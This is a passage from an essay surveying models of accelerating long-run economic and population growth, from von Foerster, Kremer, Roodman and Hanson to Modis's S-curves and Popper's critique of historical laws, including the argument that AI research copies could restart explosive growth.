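Demographers had objected at once that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. They were right, but the formula breaks that limit only in its last year and a half. The objection is stronger when based on family size, because from 1977 onward the formula has the population doubling in under 25 years, which requires more than four surviving children per couple. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that events would refute the forecast in record time, but he was wrong as far as the headcount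 goes.

In October 2026, *Science* published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, who calls the failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". The data covered more than nineteen centuries, though, so any exceptional circumstances had lasted for a good part of recorded history. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the irony. Rocha, who had discussed the original paper with von Foerster, says it was never a literal forecast. By his account, von Foerster wanted to show that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself, and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

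The 1960 paper partly supports Rocha. In its subtitle, the population approaches infinity only if it keeps growing as before, and the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to reduce the average family to slightly more than two children. The 1962 reply to critics also contrasts "projections" with "forecasts" in its title. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less sure. He went through von Foerster's papers and found nothing that fully settles what he meant. Von Foerster always defended the article as if it were serious, then never wrote about human population again. Even if Rocha is right about the intention, Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who uses the same equation in earnest, as several later writers have.

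Cohen's own criticism is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation. The paper did express hope for smaller families, but the measures it mentioned were laws and taxes. MacEachern found a letter whose prediction came closer to what happened. In November 1960, a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself.

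### Kremer's derivation

The 1960 paper gave a reason for the growth rate to rise with population, but not for it to rise in proportion to population. Kremer derived this proportionality from two assumptions.

The first comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population grows to the limit of its food supply. Let A be the level of technology and P the population, working a fixed amount of land. Output is

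Y = A × P^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Dividing by P gives an income per person of A / P^(1−α). When income rises above subsistence, the population grows until it has pushed income back down. In the long run, then, A / P^(1−α) stays constant, which means that

growth rate of A = (1−α) × growth rate of P

Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share of output, 1−α. With that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

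His second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. If r is research productivity per person, then

growth rate of A = r × P

Putting the two together gives

growth rate of P = r/(1−α) × P

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so B is 1, almost exactly what the 1960 paper found.

The second assumption is open to challenge, because it treats every invention as a percentage improvement. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version:

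growth rate of A = r × P / A^(1−φ)

With φ = 1 this is Kremer's original equation. With φ = 0, a given number of people adds a fixed amount to technology each year, a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. With φ below 0, even the amount added shrinks as technology advances. Following the same steps as before leads to

B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ)

If land's share is a third, B is 1 when φ is 1, two-thirds when φ is 0, and one-third when φ is −1. It falls to zero only at φ = −2. Discoveries can therefore become much harder and growth will still accelerate, as long as rising output keeps increasing the population, because the growing number of potential inventors compensates.

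Kremer tested the relationship on estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990, though the earliest estimates are very rough. Each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Extrapolating that slope from the 1960 population of three billion gives an infinite population in about 2023, close to the date in the 1960 paper.

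However, the slope hasn't been constant. If B is 1, Kremer's population figures give 2.4 percentage points of growth per billion people from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, 0.25 from 1 CE to 1600, and 0.42 from 1600 to 1960. Growth rates clearly rose over the whole period, but the strength of the feedback varied about tenfold.

Kremer also considered a rival theory, in which technology speeds up by itself, regardless of population. The theory fits the population record only if φ is about 4. But then the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made it grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened. Kremer concedes that φ could have been 4 in earlier times and dropped since, but he finds it implausible that one innovation did more to bring about the next before systematic science than after it. This counts against any law on which knowledge alone drives the acceleration.

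### Four regions cut off by the sea

A correlation between two rising quantities is weak evidence that one causes the other, so Kremer looked for populations that couldn't borrow each other's inventions. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges and largely separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania until about 1500 CE. If all four regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest region had the most people. Its people should then have invented the most, giving it the most advanced technology and the highest population density.

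According to Kremer, the ranking of regions by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by land area. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked even Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, a still smaller island near Tasmania, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

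There are 24 ways to rank four regions, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 24 if land area has nothing to do with technology. Including Flinders Island lowers it to 1 in 120. Kremer also used the model to calculate how many people per square kilometer each region should have had, after choosing the strength of the feedback so that the Old World came out right:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Predicted by the model |
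|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that Australia and Tasmania barely grew, but it is off by a factor of six for the Americas. The calculation also needs a feedback about six times as strong as the one Kremer estimated from world population. This second problem looks less serious because the feedback was unusually strong before 1 CE, when most of the separation took place.

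This is the best evidence for the link between people and ideas, because it comes close to an experiment. Still, it consists of only four or five cases with a well-known outcome. A larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and the ranking can't separate that advantage from the advantage of having more inventors. The test does count against a law that sets the same pace everywhere regardless of circumstances, since such a law would not explain why Tasmania lost techniques during the same millennia that the Old World gained them.

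### Roodman's random economy

Roodman applied the loop to output instead of population because he considers output a better sign of a society's capacity to innovate. He offered his projection as an "outside view", which starts from the historical record and ignores the particulars of the present. The usual inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up.

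Roodman also wanted to represent accidents such as the Black Death and the fall of Rome. On average, output in his model follows g = s × y^B, but random shocks keep changing it, and their effects carry forward. Early luck makes an economy larger, which makes it grow faster. In one of his first twenty simulated histories, output becomes infinite before 3000 BCE, and in others it hasn't done so by 5000 CE. The median date for infinite output is 1527 in simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. Starting from the known output of 2019 gives the much narrower range around 2047.

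His estimate of B for output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, much lower than the value of about 1 that von Foerster and Kremer found for population. Part of the difference presumably comes from the decades after 1960, when output multiplied but its growth rate did not rise. A lower B also fits the older population figures better. With B at 0.55, the strength of the feedback varies about threefold across the three periods since 10,000 BCE, instead of tenfold.

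A model with one variable may look like mere curve-fitting, so Roodman shows that it follows from standard economics. In the growth model of the economist Robert Solow, people reinvest part of output in machines and skills, while technology improves at a fixed rate that the model doesn't explain. Roodman lets people invest in technology too. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of labor, one of capital, one of skills and one of technology, and suppose that each generation adds to every unit an amount equal to current output:

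| Generation | Each input, including technology | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

In a toy economy, doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. Without better technology, output grows only exponentially. With investment in technology, it multiplies by 4, then 9, then 49. In continuous time, this economy has a B of exactly one half, which is not far from Roodman's estimate, though the agreement may be luck.

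*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the fitted model gives an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, and a chance of about one in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. Roodman doesn't believe such numbers, which account for random shocks and errors in the estimates but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. He calls the model the best statistical description of world economic history he has seen, but adds that this distinction is worth little.

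He also tested the model at each date from 1600 on by refitting it to the earlier data only and checking where actual output fell among the simulated paths. Output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, but low for the four latest figures, from 1990 on. Highs and lows would not cluster like this if shocks were independent, as the model assumes. The nineteenth century probably did break with the earlier pattern, and something else has held growth down since.

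### Why the loop broke

Kremer's equations assume that the population instantly grows to match any improvement in technology. Real populations have a maximum speed. In general,

growth rate of income per person = growth rate of A − (1−α) × growth rate of P

The loop between population and technology leads to lasting prosperity once it runs fast enough, because population growth can no longer hold income per person down to subsistence. If technology improves by 1.5% a year and land's share of income is a third, the population would have to grow by 4.5% a year to do that, more than twice the highest rate the world has ever reached. At 2% population growth, income per person rises by about 0.8% a year.

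Once people become prosperous, more output no longer leads to more people. More food means more surviving children when incomes are low, but parents have fewer children at higher incomes. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists, including that parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, and that women gain more from paid work. Demographers call this fall in births, together with the fall in deaths that precedes it, the demographic transition. Kremer's full model reproduces the 1960s peak in world population growth without famine or environmental collapse, although he wrote in 1993, when the peak had already passed.

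In a 2019 essay, Scott Alexander, who credited most of his argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, dated the break to about 1960. On their account, the industrial revolution may have been the time when technology began to improve faster than the population could grow, rather than a burst of unusually fast progress. Societies then turned their extra output into machines instead of more people, and machines such as tractors replaced many farmhands but did not invent anything.

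This also explains why growth didn't collapse after 1960. In Jones's version, with φ below 1, a population that grows at a steady rate n produces steady technological growth of n/(1−φ), while a constant population produces slower and slower growth. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the theory can therefore account for two facts that seem to conflict: world output has accelerated over ten thousand years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Kremer had already fitted both the old acceleration and modern growth, with φ at 0.4 and research output rising slightly more than in proportion to population. Because he chose two numbers to fit two facts, the fit shows only that the theory is consistent with them.

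### Turning output into researchers

If the loop broke because output stopped producing more people, another source of ideas could repair it. Alexander and Christiano suggest AI. A society that can build machines to do research can spend its output on more of them, and their ideas raise output further. The machines wouldn't have to be smarter than people, as long as more money bought more of them.

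In Kremer's derivation, P can stand for copies of an AI system instead of people. Subsistence then becomes the cost of chips and electricity, and companies add copies until one more would only just pay for itself. The algebra stays the same, so B is still 1 − (1−α)(1−φ), where 1−α is now the share of whatever can't be multiplied, such as land or scarce minerals. The nine-month limit doesn't apply to copying software, and there is no obvious reason for copying to slow as income rises.

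The argument fails if φ is too low. If the fixed inputs have a share of one-third, growth accelerates when φ is −1, because B is then 1/3, but slows when φ is −3, because B is then −1/3, however many copies there are. The derivation also assumes that AI can take over all of research. If people still have to do one essential part of it, their pace limits the rest. Whether people will still be needed has to be judged from the evidence on AI research.

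Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, at which world output would double in under three years. Holden Karnofsky puts the loop at the center of his case for a possible growth explosion this century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he says he thinks the historical data fit, though ambiguously. If they didn't, he would be somewhat less confident, but he argues that the theoretical case would still stand, because most growth models imply an explosion once machines do all research and all production of goods. He thinks automating research alone would probably be enough. On this version of the view, the forecast depends mainly on what AI systems can do, and the record since the Stone Age is supporting evidence.

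The view includes no law beyond the loop between people and ideas. It doesn't cover the Cambrian explosion, and Roodman doubts that it applies even to early toolmakers, whose inventions, before language existed, may have spread no faster than their descendants did. The acceleration also requires extra output to produce extra minds able to have and share ideas. Judging by population figures, this condition held loosely for some ten thousand years and then failed within a couple of generations, when people were richer and better educated than ever before. Faster growth isn't guaranteed to turn out well either, and Roodman thinks that world output might plunge as well as spike.

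## The view that growth comes in separate eras or levels off

If population and ideas drive each other's growth, the farming and industrial revolutions are two stretches of one accelerating curve, with some luck added. But many economic historians think each revolution changed how economies grow, and the economist Robin Hanson built a model on that idea. The physicist Theodore Modis doubts endless acceleration because he expects everything that grows to level off.

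### Hanson's growth eras

An economy's growth rate can rise even when each of its sectors grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector worth 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new sector worth 1 doubles every 15. At first the economy grows by 0.08% a year. After 150 years the old sector is worth 1,122 and the new one 1,024, and the economy grows by 2.2% a year.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) treats all of economic history as a series of eras of exponential growth. According to Roodman, Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long span. He took 54 estimates of gross world product going back to two million BCE, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, and looked for the combination of exponential curves that best fit them. He measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so that a 10% miss counted equally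 in every period.

A plain sum of three exponentials fitted badly, because the change from farming to industry took longer than a plain sum allows. Hanson could fix this by adding a fourth exponential, but he preferred to keep three and combine them with a more flexible formula:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old way of growing, y is the new one, and a larger a makes the switch from x to y more abrupt. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If a is close to zero, the switch takes centuries. The best values were 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that foragers and farmers competed for the same land and labor, while better farming released workers for industry.

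| Era | Doubling time | Becomes the largest part | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson estimated the speed of a possible next era by assuming that the next jump would resemble one of the three earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In the abstract of another version of the paper, he wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" an era with a doubling time measured in days.

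The precision is misleading. One of the three cases is the brain size of the largest-brained animals, which isn't an economic quantity, so only two economic transitions remain. The world economy has also never doubled in 6.3 years. That figure is the doubling time Hanson's formula gives once industry has fully taken over, and he put the actual doubling time around 2000 at roughly 15 years. If we start from the 19 years that world output took to double after 2000, the same method gives doubling times between four and 21 weeks. Hanson's other model, a simple sum of four exponentials, fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%) but gives a next doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

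The date when the next era would begin is even less certain. If the current era lasts for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-exponential model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his data, but the model he preferred predicted only 22-fold.

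Since 2000, Hanson's preferred model has instead overestimated growth. It implies about 5.2% a year between 2000 and 2019, while the actual rate was about 3.7%. Part of the gap may come from his data, which include an allowance for the value of new kinds of goods. Still, growth has not yet reached the full industrial-era rate that he uses to calculate the next era's.

Growth that comes in separate eras can still make output infinite at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does. If every era lasted ten doublings and were 150 times as fast as the one before, an era with a two-week doubling time would be over in 20 weeks. The next would take 22 hours, and all the eras after that, though endless in number, would together take about nine minutes. Hanson thinks an endless series of eras is unreasonable and expects physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next jump. In *A note on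 historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why the eras should follow any pattern.

### What changed between the eras

Historians who believe in separate eras point to differences that a single growth rate hides. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) suggests that human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers. People who move constantly also can't accumulate much capital. Farmers could, and their economies grew as they cleared land, bred better crops and animals, and spread techniques they had discovered in practice. But nearly all of them were poor and uneducated, and organized research hardly existed.

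Farmers also had little energy to work with. The historian Wrigley argues that productivity had to stay low as long as people got motion from muscles and heat from wood, since both depend on plant growth. Coal supplied heat, he explains in an article for the economics website VoxEU, but mechanical work still depended on muscle until the steam engine turned heat into motion.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that the decisive change was in knowledge. Before the industrial revolution, craftsmen often knew that a technique worked without knowing why, and scholars studied nature with little interest in techniques. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains how the two groups began to help each other. Discoveries about air pressure and vacuums improved the steam engine, for example, and an understanding of oxygen improved steelmaking. The Nobel committee contrasts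 this with England and Sweden between 1300 and 1700, when even the printing press had no visible effect on long-run income per person. However, flat incomes are weak evidence for a separate era, because Kremer's model also predicts them.

Robert Allen's account of Britain in a VoxEU article shows how a change of regime might happen. He begins with England's success in selling woolen cloth and its later colonial trade, which helped London grow from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700. The city ran short of wood, and by the end of the sixteenth century firewood and charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same energy. Londoners built houses with narrow fireplaces and chimneys that could burn coal, which made shipping coal down the coast from Northumberland worthwhile. Meanwhile, the demand for workers kept British wages high.

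High wages and cheap fuel made labor-saving machines worth buying. Suppose a machine costs £10 and saves 300 days of work over its lifetime. If a day's work costs a shilling (a twentieth of a pound), the machine saves £15. At half that wage it saves £7.50, and its buyer loses money. Allen thinks this explains why the spinning jenny, a machine for spinning several threads at once, spread much more widely in England than in France. A French official smuggled one into France in 1771, and the government promoted it. By the late 1780s there were more than 20,000 in England and only 900 in France.

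The machines were profitable only in Britain, so only there was it worth paying for the research to develop them. High wages also helped parents pay for their children's schooling and apprenticeships, which gave inventors skilled workers. Engineers then made the machines more efficient. A steam engine burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in the early eighteenth century and only two by the mid-nineteenth. That made steam power profitable even where coal was expensive, and industry spread. On this account, Britain crossed a threshold to self-sustaining growth because of particular prices.

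Other historians dispute those prices. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, found that hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned little and that their wages didn't rise much before the machines arrived. Allen replied that much of their evidence on spinners' output came from schools and charities that selected people for being unproductive. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, compared English counties and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little. This is evidence against Allen's account of wages, but it is weaker evidence about coal, because even counties far from the mines may have had cheaper fuel than most of Europe and Asia.

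Historians disagree about what triggered industrialization, but all of their proposed triggers were local. According to Garfinkel, China had about 30 times as many people as Britain but showed little sign that it was about to industrialize. The feedback loop between population and ideas can explain why the Old World led the smaller continents, but not why industry began in Britain.

### Several eras or one noisy curve

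A model with more adjustable numbers can fit almost any history better, so a better fit alone does not show that the eras are real. Hanson's preferred formula needs a starting size and a growth rate for each of its three exponentials, plus two numbers for the transitions. That makes eight, against three for a simple hyperbola. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano argues that any particular set of eras therefore starts out less probable than a simpler curve. He adds that three plain exponentials fit terribly after 1500, where the data are most reliable.

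With its eight parameters, Hanson's model of separate eras fits the data much better than his best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The average error is 1.7% for the eras and 10% for the hyperbola. With 54 data points, the usual statistical penalties for extra parameters would still favor the eras. But these penalties assume that each error is independent of the last, and Hanson's errors come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Christiano compares the eras with Roodman's curve, which, unlike Hanson's hyperbola, allows for chance events.

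A single curve can also fit De Long's figures. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fits one with a feedback exponent between 0.5 and 0.75, a range that includes Roodman's 0.55, but also finds that growth fell far behind the curve during the twentieth century. This long slowdown is surprising on either view, but less so for a model in which growth within an era is steady.

Garfinkel gives more weight to what historians know about the different economies than to the simplicity of a single curve. He points out that South Korea has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea for much of their history, so institutions can hold growth back regardless of an economy's size. Perhaps such obstacles affected every country before the industrial revolution and only some countries afterward. A sum of exponentials fits the data after 1500 badly, but he sees no reason why it should fit a messy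 transition that spread from country to country.

Christiano objects that a long list of differences between farming and industry makes a sudden change harder to explain, because the explanation must cover why they all changed together. If they changed at random times, overall growth would accelerate smoothly. Garfinkel answers that they did change within a few centuries, and that accounts like Allen's explain how one change led to another. He concedes that such explanations are never entirely satisfying. He also audited the ancient data and found it mostly unreliable, so he cannot rule out either view.

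Roodman accepts that acceleration may come in episodes, but he objects that nobody has derived Hanson's eras from a theory of how an economy's present state affects its growth. Taken literally, Hanson's model has an industrial sector that was already doubling every 6.3 years in the Stone Age. To get the sector's size in 10,000 BCE, we would have to divide its present size by a number with 575 digits, which leaves far less than a single tool. Hanson suggests that a new way of growing becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That is more plausible, but his equations don't contain such a threshold, so they can't be used to predict the next one.

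The eras therefore support a weaker conclusion than a law would. Garfinkel reasons that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should consider another jump more likely than not. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show what would cause the jump or when it would happen.

### Modis and the S-curve

Modis denies that anything grows exponentially for good. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he begins with rabbits in a fenced field. They multiply in proportion to their number, but also in proportion to the room that is left. The result is an S-curve:

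X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

X is the size at time t, M is the ceiling, α is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when X reaches half of M. A forecaster fits the curve by adjusting M, α and t₀ until it passes as close as possible to the data.

The trouble is that early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny compared with the other term, and the formula reduces to

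X ≈ M e^(−αt₀) × e^(αt)

This is an ordinary exponential. The ceiling M and the midpoint t₀ appear only in the combination M e^(−αt₀), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same early curve. If α is 0.1 per year, the early curve looks the same when the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint seven years later, or when the ceiling is a thousand times as high and the midpoint 69 years later.

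Modis gives a good example from American oil. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits the total amount of oil produced about as well as an S-curve does, so nearly a century of data was not enough to tell which was right. The curves separated only when the total had reached about 20% of the ceiling he estimated.

Modis calculates that an exponential runs 15% above the matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and he thinks most people would notice a gap of that size. So a trend that is just beginning to bend can still grow by a factor of about seven. But a trend that hasn't started to bend could have any amount of growth left. To cover that case, Modis adds a rule that nothing seriously affects society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. If so, any trend that already matters can grow by little more than a factor of ten.

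His own work on population contradicts this rule. An S-curve fitted to the years 1900 to 2009 levels off below about 10 billion people, but when he fitted one to the years since the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of 75% either way. If the higher ceiling is right, humanity is still below 1% of its final size, yet it has certainly already had a serious effect.

### Modis's forecasts

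For Moore's law, Modis expected at most three more doublings after 2012, or less than an eightfold increase in the number of transistors on a chip. He had set the curve in advance to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. Intel's 2012 Poulson processor had about 3 billion transistors, while Nvidia's 2022 H100 graphics processor has 80 billion. The two chips do different jobs, and Modis had counted only Intel's microprocessors, but the industry clearly had more than three doublings left.

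He made a broader forecast about complexity, based on a list of 28 milestones since the Big Bang. He assumed that all were equally important and that a milestone brings more change the sooner the next one follows. An exponential and an S-shaped process fitted the past about equally well, but they gave very different dates for the next milestones:

| Next milestones after 2000 | First | Second | Third |
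|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 |
| S-curve | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |

Under the exponential curve, milestones would have arrived every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite within another year. That didn't happen, which counts against this exponential but doesn't confirm the S-curve, since a slower acceleration would also fit the evidence. Modis dated the peak of change to the mid-1990s. People who regard the AI systems of the 2020s as a milestone would say it came earlier than the S-curve predicted, but his method has no independent test of what counts as a milestone.

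His forecast for the internet was clearer, and it was wrong. In 2005 he argued that the American boom was over and that use had reached its ceiling of 72% of the population. Outside the United States and the European Union, he expected use to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. More than 90% of Americans were online by the early 2020s, and about two-thirds of the world's population was online by 2024.

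Modis expected a new S-curve to begin after a decade or so of slow growth. But if a new curve can begin whenever growth passes the old ceiling, no amount of growth can refute the claim that growth follows S-curves. Someone who looks for S-curves in history can impose them as easily as Kurzweil can impose exponentials. Modis even found one in the gaps between versions of Microsoft Windows, and concluded from it that the technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012.

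### Adding up the curves

Kurzweil answers such ceilings with a series of paradigms. In Fisher and Severini's summary, each paradigm's S-curve is steeper than the ones before. Modis replies that the series itself follows a larger S-curve. He cites the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and the Italian railways, which came in three waves.

Both of them are describing possible series. Suppose three technologies, ten years apart, have added 1, 10 and 100 units to some total, which now stands at 111. Here are three ways to continue:

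| Each later technology adds | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much as the one before | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 | 111,111 |
| The same amount, 100 | 111 | 211 | 311 | 411 |
| Half as much as the one before | 111 | 161 | 186 | 198.5 |

Kurzweil expects something like the first row and Modis something like the third, which never passes 211. All three rows are identical for the first thirty years, so we can't use those years to tell who is right. Modis's examples don't settle the question either. There are only so many stable elements to find and so many places in Italy that need a railway, so those ceilings were there from the start. Computing must have a physical ceiling too, as Kurzweil accepts, but it could be very far above present machines.

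In another comment on Garfinkel's essay, the economic historian Anton Howes describes growth as a series of flattening curves that together look exponential only when they follow one another closely. The first farms to replace plows with tractors, for example, gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. Howes adds that an invention can raise total output only in proportion to the size of the sector that uses it. A brilliant improvement in manufacturing would hardly have raised total output in 1300, when most people farmed. It would also raise output less today than a century ago, because manufacturing has shrunk as a share of the economy.

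Choosing between the rows of the table requires knowing what produces the next technology. The economic historian Graeme Snooks has long criticized forecasters who project curves without a causal model. In his theory, people pursue prosperity by whatever strategy brings the most of it, such as conquest, trade or new technology, and growth slows once they have exhausted that strategy. He argues that the farming and industrial revolutions happened when people had exhausted an older set of techniques. This proposes a cause that could be checked against particular societies. But like Kurzweil's account of paradigms, his theory explains only why people look for the next technology and leaves open why they should find it.

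## The view that history has no law of growth

Snooks wants forecasters to replace bare curves with a causal theory. Fisher and Severini report that he also accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the word its hostile sense, using it for the belief that history follows laws from which we can foretell its course. Popper first presented his case against such laws in a 1936 paper, then published it as articles in the 1940s and as a book, *The Poverty of Historicism*, in 1957. He was thinking of politics, and dedicated the book to the victims of fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". But his argument is about what anyone can infer from a single history, so it also applies to curves of invention.

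### Trends and laws

Popper's argument depends on the difference between a law and a trend, which belongs to a single course of events. In passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, he grants that the evolution of life obeys many causal laws, including those of mechanics, chemistry and natural selection. But he says a description of the whole sequence only records something that happened once. Someone might guess a general law correctly from one case, but scientists can't take the guess seriously until they have tested it on new cases, and there is no second history of life to test it on. Similarly, he says, we couldn't foresee the butterfly by watching a single caterpillar, however carefully.

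Popper's other argument is that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that explain it. He gives the example of a thread that snaps. The general law is that threads of this type break under any load above one pound, and the particular condition is that somebody hung two pounds on this one. With a load of half a pound, the same law holds but the thread doesn't snap. We can explain trends in the same way, by laws and conditions together. Marx saw a trend for the means of production to accumulate, and Popper remarks that we should hardly expect it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He thinks historicists treat their trends as unconditional and can't imagine what would end them.

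The argument from conditions is the stronger of the two. A unique process can be predictable if its parts obey laws that people have tested elsewhere. Our solar system also has only one history, yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because they have tested the law of gravity on comets, moons and falling weights. In *Understanding History*, the American Marxist George Novack makes a similar reply to Popper, arguing that kinds of tools and labor recur, so history doesn't consist only of unique events. For instance, farming began independently in several parts of the world, and Kremer found four regions that the sea had cut off from one another, but nobody can observe a second complete history that runs from stone tools to computers.

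### The four steps under Popper's test

Popper's distinction does not challenge the first step of the acceleration argument, which is that some measure of invention has sped up since the first stone tools. Such a speedup would be a fact about one course of events, and historians could check it like any other fact.

The curve alone can't establish the next step in the argument, that a single process produced all of it. Popper allows for many laws operating together, and several unrelated causes can add up to a smooth total. To test for a single process, we have to look for its effects in data other than the data that suggested it. Kremer did this by comparing the isolated regions. His test supports a link between population and invention, but only among humans in the last twelve thousand years, a small part of the curve that Kurzweil draws.

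Whether the process continues depends on conditions. Kremer's loop broke in the 1960s, even though people went on having ideas and copying them, because extra output no longer produced extra people. Popper would call this an explained trend whose conditions had ended. Kurzweil's explanation also requires firms and investors to keep paying for better computers. A war could close the few factories that make advanced chips, or investors could lose money and stop investing.

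The predicted date for superhuman machines then becomes conditional. If spending on computing keeps growing at a certain rate, and if engineers get as much for their money as before, computing power per dollar will reach a certain level by 2045. This is a reasonable forecast, but anyone who doubts the conditions can reject it. It also covers only computing power, not what machines can do with it.

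Popper later added a more general argument, which an article on the website Mises Wire sets out in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences history; we can't predict the future growth of knowledge; so we can't predict the future of history. One argument for the second step is that anybody who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. But this rules out predicting the content of discoveries but not their pace. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone may be able to forecast the price of batteries without knowing which chemical improvement will lower it.

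In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1959) doubted that anyone believed in the unconditional laws that Popper attacked. While reading Popper's book, he often stopped to ask who had ever maintained what Popper was "so efficiently destroying". In the debate about acceleration, Kurzweil comes closest, because he states his law for every evolutionary process, but even he accepts that matter and energy limit computation. Roodman doesn't trust his own projection, Karnofsky offers his as a guess, and Bostrom attaches conditions, so Popper's argument hardly applies to them.

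### Three kinds of circular argument

The charge that the acceleration argument is circular covers several different mistakes, and few authors make all of them.

Kurzweil partly builds his conclusion into a definition when he defines evolution as the creation of increasing order. This definition settles the direction of evolution but not its acceleration, since order could increase at a constant rate, like a pile that gains one brick a day. He still has to show the acceleration from data. His argument becomes circular only if he treats every slowdown, however long, as a pause between two paradigms. Farnam Street raises this problem about a supposed law of increasing technological complexity, asking whether anyone could test it, since believers tend to interpret all new evidence in its light. Kurzweil could avoid the problem by saying how long a pause would have to last to refute his claim.

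Modis runs the same risk with an S-curve, which levels off instead of continuing to accelerate. Fisher and Severini think an S-curve suits something with a built-in maximum, such as the percentage of people who use the internet. But they object that when Modis applies it to history as a whole, his model assumes what it is meant to explain.

Another mistake is to choose evidence based on the expected result. Adams took his doubling times for the centuries before 1840 from his theory, so they can't confirm it. Kurzweil's milestone chart raises the related question of who chose the milestones.

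Surveys of experts can have the same defect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and concluded from polls of researchers instead that machines would probably match humans by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that the polls still reflected Kurzweil's argument. People who think the question silly are less likely to answer it. In the more recent poll, only 31% of those invited responded, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. If many of them had taken their dates from Kurzweil, Bostrom was relying on an argument he had rejected. Fisher and Severini don't show that they had, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the polls as independent support.

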